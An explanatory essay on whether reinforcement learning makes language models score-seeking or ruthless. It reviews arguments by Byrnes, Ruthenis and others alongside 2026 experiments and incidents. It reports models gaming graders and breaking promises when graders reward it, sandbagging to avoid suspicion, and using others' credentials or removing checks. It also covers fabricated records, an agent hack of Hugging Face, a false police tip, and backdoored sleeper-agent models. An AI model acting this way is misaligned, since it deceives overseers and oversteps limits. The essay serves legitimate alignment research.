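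Perhaps a language model could replace the code. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* proposes asking a future GPT model whether an outcome is good or bad and using its answers as an adequate statement of human values. But according to the essay, this wouldn't make another AI care about those values.

Byrnes also objects that an AI that got all its competence from rewards would need much stronger training than a language model does. When developers train a language model too strongly against a learned judge, the model finds strange outputs that the judge scores highly, which may be as odd as "bean bean bean". Developers prevent this by keeping the model close to its pretrained state, which works because pretraining has already made it competent. If the AI trained only on rewards were also a good planner, it might find the judge's mistakes and exploit them intelligently,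 with results much worse than nonsense text.

A reward can also be wrong because the people who wrote it confused what they want with how they expect to get it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A hospital might reward an AI for shorter waiting lists because it wants healthier patients. An AI that treated short lists as the goal could shorten them by making it harder for patients to join.

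Even with a perfect reward function, an AI could choose a bad plan, because it has to choose before it receives the plan's reward. The kind of AI that Byrnes expects would choose using a learned estimate of how good each plan will be. That estimate may be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the AI has tried before. The actual reward usually corrects the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function or release a copy of the AI.

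### The sharp left turn

The second difficulty Byrnes adds is that an AI that keeps learning becomes a different AI. In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, used the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities start to carry over to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. The usual comparison is with human evolution, which selected for hunger and a sex drive because they led our ancestors to leave more descendants. Humans later invented science, which works in almost every area, and used it to make contraceptives, which let people have sex without having children.

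In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point when an AI starts open-ended learning without human help. Such an AI would keep changing its own situation, because each discovery gives it new options and new ways to think about the old ones. The paper describes optimists as believing that a firm wish to be helpful can guide an AI in very unfamiliar circumstances. Pessimists ask whether that wish would survive as the AI's concepts keep changing.

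A change in someone's concepts can change what they value. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) gives the example of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. Most people would welcome that change. But an AI that cares about conscious beings might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist, and it is hard to predict what it would care about then.

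Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), rejects the comparison with evolution. Human brains could always learn far faster than evolution, but until culture developed, most of what a person learned died with them. Culture released this unused capacity, which Pope estimates at roughly a billionfold, all at once. Pope sees nothing in AI research that could suddenly release a similar capacity. Byrnes answers that Pope explains how people pass on ideas but leaves out how they select good ones and build on them. Pope's argument is a good reason to doubt that the change will be sudden. A gradual change would give people more time to notice an AI's aims changing, but the aims could still change.

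Learning during use also makes an AI harder to test. Developers today freeze a coding assistant's weights before they test and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this practice with an assistant that keeps changing while people use it. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many alignment methods assume a single model that stays the same.

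Byrnes doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise a stronger one in these conditions. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. The supervisor can't judge one of its decisions in isolation, because each depends on what the AI has learned over those months. If the supervisor learns all of it too, the same new ideas may change its own aims.

How serious this is depends on how the AI learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers the risks much worse when learning can change the AI without limit and people can't read the changes. If the AI learns by keeping notes in plain text, developers can inspect and filter them, or delete them if the AI has drifted too far. For AI that learns by changing its weights, the essay suggests a little character training every day before the model goes back into use. *Angles of attack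 for continual learning safety* recommends research on making a model's character harder to override, even by retraining its weights. Byrnes doesn't expect AI that learns only through notes to get very far. If he is right, open-ended discovery will take more than the safest kind of learning.

### The dilemma applied to the models of 2026

In February 2026 Byrnes framed this as a dilemma in which the protection that imitation provides is lost either way. Either language models keep relying mainly on imitation and a different kind of AI reaches superintelligence, or developers get language models to superintelligence by giving them the full power of consequentialism.

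On this view, how hard an AI is to align depends on where it gets its competence, not on whether people call it a language model. Two systems with the same design and pretraining could still need very different safety measures if one used rewards to choose among human habits and the other had learned nearly everything it could do from rewards.

The leading models of 2026 have helped make major discoveries and have had a lot of reinforcement learning, but it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from that training and how much from pretraining. Byrnes says that developers could spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining without making pretraining's influence irrelevant. Experiments on smaller models mostly suggest that rewards select and combine abilities the models already had, but we can't be sure that this is true of the largest models.

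When a reader asked what would make him reconsider, Byrnes described three results that would confuse him to varying degrees:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and got a model that wasn't ruthless.
- He would probably be confused if a model had so much of this training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still wasn't ruthless.
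- He might be confused by a well-behaved model whose results were astronomically improbable for its base model, with a chance of perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even with the cleverest methods of drawing answers out of it.

The condition about clever methods matters a great deal for long proofs. The shortest version of the Riemann proof has about 76,000 lines. If a base model wrote each line correctly 99% of the time, its chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt would be about 10⁻³³². But if a program checked every line and had the model retry each mistake, the model would need only about 77,000 attempts at individual lines. A real checker can't determine whether a valid line is useful, so the true number would be much higher. Even so, a base model could be extremely unlikely to write the proof on its own but able to write it with help. We therefore can't conclude from the proof alone that rewards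 supplied most of Claude's competence.

If imitation still supplies most of these models' capability, Byrnes's argument implies that they will struggle once they have to build on many new concepts of their own. More reinforcement learning should then make them more reliable without greatly changing their character, and the main danger will come from a different kind of AI. If rewards now supply most of the capability, there is less reason to expect a limit on what the models discover, and they should behave worse as this training increases. *Physics of RL* reaches a related conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which more varied reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to start reasoning about how to get reward. Even if such reasoning is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant.

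Mathematics is a poor place to look for this change in conduct. A proof checker is very hard to fool, so a model trained with one gets little practice at making bad work look good. It could get nearly all its mathematical ability from rewards without learning to deceive anyone. We would learn more from areas where people or other AI models judge the work, such as business advice or research reports, because a model can earn rewards there by seeming to do well.

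The dilemma also has little bearing on the period before superintelligence. Models that use rewards to combine human-like steps have already gone further than Ruthenis expected in 2023, and they may go much further before anyone needs a new kind of AI. Known methods might keep them safe until then. In the discussion of *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) lists several that companies have not fully used. They could fix the exercises that reward cheating, limit the amount of reinforcement learning, or follow it with another round of preference training in which conscientious experts spend hours on each judgement. He has no strong opinion on whether this would be enough for more powerful models trained much as they are today, but he expects it to fail if the models ever begin to learn indefinitely from their own results.

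## How alignment changes as reinforcement learning grows

If language models behave decently because they imitate people, they should cheat and deceive more often as reinforcement learning accounts for more of their ability, unless developers work to prevent this. AI companies have in effect been testing this prediction since reasoning models appeared in 2024.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures to show that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, he compared models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text, with an index of what they can do after all their training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss (about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index.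 GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. We can't tell from this what share of o3's total competence came from rewards, but nearly all of its improvement over GPT-4o must have come from something other than better pretraining.

### Byrnes's three stages

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes draws the prediction as three pie charts, one for each stage of training. The charts use his division of a base model's behaviour into lasting kindness, conditional kindness (which would end if betrayal became worthwhile) and incoherence. They have no numbers, but if the shares after pretraining were 54%, 6% and 40%, preference training might change them to 81%, 9% and 10%. Lasting kindness would still be nine times as common as conditional kindness.

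Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then selects for whatever succeeds, by any means. In the third chart, conditional kindness grows and everything else shrinks, so the shares might become 60%, 35% and 5%. Byrnes bases this partly on his theoretical reasons for expecting ruthlessness and partly on complaints from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated much more than earlier chatbots.

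Byrnes suggests thinking of reinforcement learning as a tradeoff in which gains in competence worsen the ratio of lasting to conditional kindness. Developers can surely make the same gains worsen the ratio less than they did at first, when many exercises had bugs that let a model succeed by cheating. He doesn't know whether developers can eliminate the tradeoff, because he thinks it would be hard to stop models entirely from behaving well just to get through training.

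The third chart puts cheating on a test and waiting to betray people in the same slice, which is its weak point. A model that edits a test so its faulty code passes has been dishonest, but it may have no inclination to betray anyone. The users' complaints are good evidence for the chart only if the two kinds of behaviour increase together.

### How a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it

Several groups have tried to turn arguments like Byrnes's into mathematics. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework developed by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

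*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by a separate group, approaches the same problem with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is how strongly an attempt shows some trait, w is how much training favours that attempt, and a bar means an average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to do better. The change in the average level of the trait is this covariance divided by the average of w.

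Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts. Cheating earns the reward 90% of the time and honest work 50%, and training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to what it earns. The average reward is then 0.54, and the covariance between cheating and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.036. The share of attempts that cheat therefore rises by 0.036 ÷ 0.54, or about 7 percentage points, in the first round. After five rounds, it reaches about 68%. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait that selection doesn't explain. Describing how neural networks train requires a similar term, because rewarding one answer also changes how the model answers other questions.

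A trait can spread in this way without causing success. *Trait Hitchhiking* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a very simple artificial system to choose among 16 actions in each of 512 situations. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality, not on the trait. The researchers made the trait more common among the good actions in one case and among the bad actions in the other. It spread in the first case and declined in the second, although the reward function was the same.

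A model could become more deceptive even if no exercise rewards deception, provided that deceptive attempts succeed more often, and it could just as well become more honest if honest attempts did better. The equation therefore gives no general reason to expect Byrnes's third chart. Whether the bad slice grows depends on which traits are correlated with success in the exercises developers use.

Apollo Research predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training exercises favour strategies that work in all of them, such as figuring out what the grader will reward. Suppose 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of exercise. A trick that works in only one kind can earn reward in 100 attempts. With 100 kinds, it can earn reward in only 10, while thinking about the grader can still earn reward in all 1,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer such thinking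 is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

### Whom o3 tried to please

A model trained to follow its developers' intentions and a model that seeks high scores will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They studied four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that trained only for capability, not safety.

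They made two copies of each snapshot and trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. If the first copy then used more single quotation marks than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

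The design requires the grader's preferences to conflict with users' preferences. In early trials without this conflict, models often assumed that what one authority liked, another would like too, so a model might follow the grader only because it thought users would agree.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They trained 36 separate copies of each snapshot and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later snapshots favored the grader more. The results changed little when the conflict was between two of the other authorities, so the model hadn't simply become more likely to act on whatever it read.

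Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
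|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents. The test therefore showed that a dishonest model would behave honestly if it thought honesty would score well, not that the documents had corrupted an honest one. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

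This is the most direct support for the prediction so far, because it follows one model through its training. But it covers only one run, most of the tasks were short, and the trend was much weaker on two of the four main coding tests. OpenAI also gave o3 safety training before releasing it. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who had studied o3's reasoning said the biggest question was how much later training had undone this tendency rather than just masked it. Their impression was that it was "definitely not completely undone".

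*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the method to look for the same effect in published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find it. This may be because Olmo 3 probably had far less of this training than o3. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many rounds of adjustment to make the method reliable, also warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

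However, Olmo 3 does change in a related way, by remarking more often that someone might be testing it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two released versions, one of which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data but was otherwise the same. That version made these remarks about twice as often. The remarks were very rare during pretraining, became common when the model learned from worked examples, almost disappeared in preference training, and returned with reinforcement learning. A model has to notice a test before it can adjust its behaviour to suit, though noticing one doesn't mean it is trying to score well.

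### What models learn from faulty exercises

The amount of reinforcement learning may matter less than what it rewards. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a trick the developers didn't intend, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the code.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a bored user try taking random expired medicines, and its ideas for making money all involved theft or violence. The experiment made people worry that one bad habit could spoil a model's whole character.

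In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Models that learned to cheat in training also behaved worse in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, helped. The model still cheats, but it has permission, so training doesn't strengthen defiance along with the cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial, since later research found that it can still leave a model with undesirable behaviour.

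*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some of the same spread from reward hacking to other misaligned behavior in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to Anthropic's models or training exercises.

Reinforcement learning that teaches models to cheat also makes them follow graders' preferences more. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to produce two models that passed programming tests by changing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave both models the same kind of test they had used for quotation marks, this time with a choice between two ways of building a list in code. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese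 model, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned something more general than how to change them.

Anthropic's most informative experiment came in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst exercises they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated constantly on graded tasks. Outside graded tasks, it behaved no worse than ordinary Claude Opus, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it.

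This goes against the assumption behind Byrnes's third chart, that cheating and treachery grow together. But Anthropic found an exception: Hacker Opus would do what it had refused to do if the prompt said that the task would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Its ethical behavior had survived a great deal of bad training, but only in tasks it didn't treat as graded. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar in o3, whose honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

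Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good conduct. OpenAI wrote realistic situations in fields such as health, law and education that put pressure on a model's honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, and rewarded the model for showing these traits. On more than 80% of over 50 tests of alignment and good behaviour, it did better than a model given the same amount of training without these situations. So rewards don't inevitably weaken what a model learned from human text. But OpenAI had to choose these rewards for this purpose, and the ordinary exercises that make a model more capable don't include them.

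Another approach is to reward the way a model reaches its answer. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes how the company Goodfire gave models math puzzles along with a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then penalized the models whenever a small detector inside them picked up signs of cheating, and says this sharply reduces cheating. It has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

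Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is less hopeful about penalties. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores. Penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think developers can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

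### What developers found in their 2026 models

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. The newer model took fewer improper actions, such as exceeding its permissions, in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

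OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misconduct that its fixed tests miss, and its *How we measure alignment* lists some of their findings. Models used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that were in their way, and made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. In a separate case from ordinary internal work, an agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. That looks more like a misunderstanding than a scheme. In the other cases, the models seem to have prioritized finishing the job, or appearing to have finished it, over respecting a limit.

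IT之家 reports that Anthropic's more capable models did better on a recent automated assessment of misalignment, in which lower scores are better. The smallest current Claude model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the most capable, scored 2.67. Kaplan used these figures to argue against limiting pretraining, since a limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty exercises can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the trend is still evidence against the idea that more capable models behave worse.

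One reason to be cautious about test scores is that more capable models are better at recognising tests. Kaplan says this complicates the Claude scores, and GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model, also describes more signs that the model knew when OpenAI was evaluating it. But OpenAI found that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, so recognising tests does not necessarily make a model look better than it is. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores are still useful for comparing models.

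There are also signs of score-seeking inside the models. Højmark and colleagues collected several from Anthropic's 2026 system cards. A version of Claude Mythos obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished exercises that were easy to cheat on from hard ones, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. These observations come from training, where the models had more reason to think about scores than they would with an ordinary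 user.

Some misconduct has affected real websites. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on such sites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

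Booth attributes this incident and the Hugging Face hack to models trying to maximise their test scores. Christiano thinks the hack followed nearly the same path as an attempted AI takeover would, though the agents weren't trying to take over and didn't treat people as obstacles. Those differences are large, but a system that breaks into a company to pass a test can do serious damage without hostile aims.

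### Capability, rewards or bad exercises

The prediction has held up fairly well for cheating on graded tasks and poorly for a general turn against people. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misconduct as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system that aims to do well in training and tests. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* drew a similar distinction, doubting that o3 would take over its own reward mechanism if it could, but expecting further training to make models at least partly score-seekers.

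The causes of changes in alignment between model generations are hard to identify. A new generation usually has better pretraining, more reinforcement learning and a larger collection of exercises, some of which will be faulty. A more capable model can find flaws that its predecessor missed, so an exercise that rewarded honest work in one generation may reward cheating in the next. Developers also change their safety training between releases. If a new model behaves better, improved safety training may have more than offset the harm from the other changes.

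The Claude scores make capability alone look like the weakest explanation. They may even fit Byrnes's theory, which concerns the share of competence that comes from rewards. A larger model can get more of its ability from human text, so it could be both more capable and closer to human norms. Checking this would require Anthropic to publish how much reinforcement learning each of the four models had.

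The evidence that the amount of reinforcement learning matters is better. The two versions of Olmo 3 had the same data and differed only in how long reinforcement learning lasted, although the researchers measured whether the models recognized tests, not whether they misbehaved. In the o3 run, the model also became more capable as training went on. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later snapshots had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the results. But they couldn't separate the effect of the amount of training from that of the quality of OpenAI's exercises.

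The evidence is strongest for faulty exercises as a cause, because experimenters have deliberately changed the exercises and seen the behaviour change. But fixing them may not be enough. Suppose every exercise were flawless, and a model aiming for high scores did exactly as well as one aiming to do what its developers intended. The covariance in the Price equation would then be zero, so score-seeking would stop spreading, but training would not remove what was already there. If reasoning about the grader also helped a model focus on what mattered, score-seeking would keep spreading even without bugs.

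The obvious experiment is to give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning, some on carefully checked exercises and others on the usual mixture. If misconduct rose with the amount of training even on the checked exercises, the trade-off Byrnes describes would look lasting. If it rose only on the usual mixture, developers could prevent much of it by writing better exercises.

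Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, at OpenAI's request. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that six Apollo staff are to spend four months checking, among other things, OpenAI's claim that its training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers. In early December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was not giving the evaluators the access it had promised, and OpenAI's head of research called this a misrepresentation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

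## What today's models can tell us about later ones

Researchers now know a fair amount about how o3, Olmo 3 and Claude behave, and about how training changed them. It is less clear how much of this applies to later, far more capable AI. Ruthenis argued in 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, that almost nothing learned from the models of the time would apply.

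The traditional arguments for catastrophe are about systems that plan towards outcomes as people do, but with more processing power and different values. The reassuring evidence comes from language models. People call both "AI", but Ruthenis thinks that treating them as the same kind of system relies on a strong claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence for it. The essay compares this to studying the brains of gorillas, which are clever but don't debate, to learn how to win a debate about moral philosophy.

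Ruthenis and the optimists agreed that language models don't secretly plot. The optimists concluded that general intelligence would be safe, while Ruthenis concluded that language models would not lead to general intelligence.

Ruthenis describes the disagreement with a philosophers' saying, "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens". Both sides roughly agree that if language models are the kind of system that becomes general intelligence, then general intelligence is safe. One side is sure that language models are that kind of system and concludes that general intelligence is safe, which is modus ponens. The other is sure that general intelligence is not safe and concludes that language models are not that kind of system, which is modus tollens. The models' good conduct supports the shared belief, but it doesn't settle which conclusion to draw.

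### An example with invented numbers

Let S be the claim that today's models are the kind of system the danger arguments describe, and let H be the claim that this kind is hard to align. Suppose today's models have a 20% chance of behaving well if S and H are both true, and an 80% chance if either is false. Two readers each give S a probability of 50% and treat it as independent of H. One starts with a probability of 50% for H, and the other starts with 95%. Both then learn that the models behave well.

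| S | H | Chance of good conduct | Unsure reader, before | Before × chance | Confident reader, before | Before × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.095 |
| True | False | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| False | True | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.475 | 0.380 |
| False | False | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.515 |

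A reader's new probability for a claim is the sum of the products in the rows where the claim is true, divided by the total of all the products. The unsure reader's new probability is (0.05 + 0.20) ÷ 0.65 = 0.38 for H, and also 0.38 for S. The confident reader's is (0.095 + 0.380) ÷ 0.515 = 0.92 for H, but only (0.095 + 0.020) ÷ 0.515 = 0.22 for S.

The confident reader does take the evidence into account. For both readers, good conduct is 1.6 times as likely if H is false as if it is true, so both should divide their odds on H by 1.6. The unsure reader's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:1.6, and the confident reader's fall from 19:1 to about 12:1, which is still over 90%. The confident reader mostly learns that today's models probably aren't the dangerous kind. Although the two readers started out agreeing about S and have seen the same evidence, they now disagree about S and are further apart on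 H.

Even an unlimited number of independent observations of good conduct like this one would lower the confident reader's probability for H only to about 0.90, because good conduct can't rule out the case in which the dangerous kind is hard to align and today's models are a different kind. Evidence about S would make more difference. If the confident reader became certain that S was true, the original observation alone would lower the probability of H from 0.95 to 0.83.

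The phrase "nearly no data" in the title of Ruthenis's essay is about right for a reader who already thinks S is very unlikely. If that reader starts by giving S a probability of 0.05 and H a probability of 0.5, their probability for H falls to 0.49. But they need a separate reason to think S so unlikely, and they can't use the title to convince anyone who doubts it.

### Evidence about what kind of system the models are

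In the comments on the 2023 essay, Ruthenis described an achievement that would be significant evidence against the essay's view. In the example, someone asks an AI to write analytical software, and the work runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. The AI notices the problem, develops new theory to solve it, and handles any further problems that come up. By the end, it has developed several layers of new concepts, each built on the last, and written software about as good as a human programmer's.

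Ruthenis wanted to see such successes routinely and in most fields, from an AI built much like today's and just as safe. The safety condition matters because Ruthenis believes that the limit on what language models can discover also keeps them safe. A commenter objected that very few people could pass this test without help.

The discoveries of 2026 have not changed Ruthenis's mind. After OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, Ruthenis wrote in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that all AI mathematics so far was "conceptually stale", meaning that it combined known pieces in predictable ways, even when the work was laborious. Ruthenis reasoned that new insights can be small, so if models were slowly getting better at having them, they should have produced some minor ones before solving a problem as big as Navier–Stokes.

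That is a good point, but Ruthenis had described the earlier results as counterexamples and similar constructions, and the Riemann proof two months later fits that description less well. The Riemann hypothesis is a general statement, and the chain of theta lifts in its proof seems to be new. Ruthenis had also written that since 2022 there had been approximately zero new evidence that the current kind of AI could lead to runaway progress. This now seems too strong, even allowing for how much Alpöge guided the work.

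Suppose the confident reader thinks the Riemann proof is twice as likely if S is true. The reader's probability for S then rises from 0.22 to 0.37, and the probability for H falls from 0.92 to 0.90. Evidence of this sort also affects how much good conduct should count, because a well-behaved model that can do more of what people do is better evidence that such systems can be aligned.

### Objections to "nearly no data"

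Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the essay overstated its case. He would have accepted the narrower claim that the good behavior of ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about catastrophic misalignment in more powerful systems, though he wouldn't have found it very original. But he thought researchers could get significant data from current models, perhaps through careful experiments on "model organisms" instead of observing ChatGPT. Researchers deliberately give these models a bad trait in order to study it, much as biologists breed flies with a disease.

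*Sleeper Agents*, a well-known example from January 2024, trained models to behave well until a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. One critic worried that people would react as if the researchers had caught a model scheming of its own accord. The reply was that the researchers had trained the models to deceive, and this was already stated in the paper's title. The experiment can't show how likely a model is to become deceptive without such training, but it shows how well a remedy works on a model that already is. Developers would need that information whatever the cause of the deception.

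Ruthenis conceded to Greenblatt that the title might not have been accurate and that wanting a catchy one might have played a part, but still mostly stood by it. Restating the claim, Ruthenis said that what language models compute as they produce each word may leave out important parts of how a general intelligence would think, so it would be bold to assume that a general intelligence will share the models' limits. Ruthenis accepted that current training provides some data on how rewards and other training pressures shape a system.

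Ruthenis wrote in the essay that nobody would study the image-recognition programs of around 2010 to find out which algorithms today's language models use. Another commenter replied that many people studied those programs because they expected similar methods to go much further, and that they were right. The commenter added that someone who went back to 2010 to learn about language models would do well to study neural networks of that kind. Ruthenis answered that people learned from this research how to inspect neural networks and what training tends to favour, but not what a language model computes.

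Both seem right about this, but alignment needs both kinds of knowledge. Someone in 2010 could have learned that networks exploit accidental patterns in their training data, which would have been a useful warning about language models. But they could not have learned whether a chatbot would flatter its users by studying networks that recognise handwritten digits.

A third commenter rejected the sharp division between general intelligence and everything else, and thought people should ask how strong and dangerous a system's goals must be for it to reach a given level of ability. Even summarising novels might have required a model that wanted novels to summarise and manipulated its users to get more of them. The commenter saw it as modest good news that language models turned out to be useful, easy to steer and apparently free of such drives.

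The commenter compared the situation to an expected alien invasion. They said it would be somewhat reassuring if scientists caught an animal from the aliens' planet that was as clever as a chimpanzee and trained it to be as helpful as a language model. Ruthenis replied with an analogy about a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby city. The puppy grows up loyal, but the tribe learns nothing from this about whether the city's rulers plan to wipe the tribe out.

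The puppy example is a good answer to anyone who judges the rulers by where they live, but it works less well as a comparison with AI, because developers build each new model partly with the methods they used on the last. The commenter thought the evidence favoured the view that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goals by only 1.5:1 or 2:1. This is close to the 1.6:1 by which good conduct counted against H in the invented example, though the two ratios concern slightly different claims. The commenter also asked when Ruthenis would start to count such evidence, if not yet, and suggested giving it more weight as systems become more like general intelligence. This seems better than switching abruptly from ignoring the evidence to counting it.

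### Whether current failures prove the danger

If good behavior in today's models is weak evidence about later AI, bad behavior should be weak evidence too. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence will be egregiously misaligned unless someone finds a new way to prevent it, but he objects when they treat the failures of current language models as direct evidence for this. The models are nice and obedient in some situations and mean, defiant or just strange in others. Byrnes thinks this mixed behavior supports "maybe there will be egregious misalignment", but not "there definitely will be".

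The stronger conclusion requires showing that no known method would prevent the problem. Examples of failure don't show this, because companies haven't yet made full use of the methods they have. Byrnes says that Yudkowsky and Soares could call current models mixed evidence or leave them out. He accepts that either change would complicate their message to policymakers, but he thinks the message would be more accurate.

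In reply to a reader, Byrnes took another writer's judgment that current AIs "seem pretty misaligned" to mean something much milder than ruthless scheming. He doesn't think people should extrapolate from current models to superintelligence. If he did extrapolate, he would guess that superintelligence probably wouldn't be egregiously misaligned, and that if it were to some degree, it might still be at least slightly nice.

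If the models had behaved badly, the confident reader in the invented example would have gone from 0.95 to 0.98 on H and from 0.5 to 0.79 on S. So this reader can reasonably take good conduct as a sign that the models aren't the dangerous kind, and bad conduct as a sign that they are. It would be inconsistent to count the failures as evidence of danger but call the models irrelevant whenever they behave well.

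### What would make the evidence carry over

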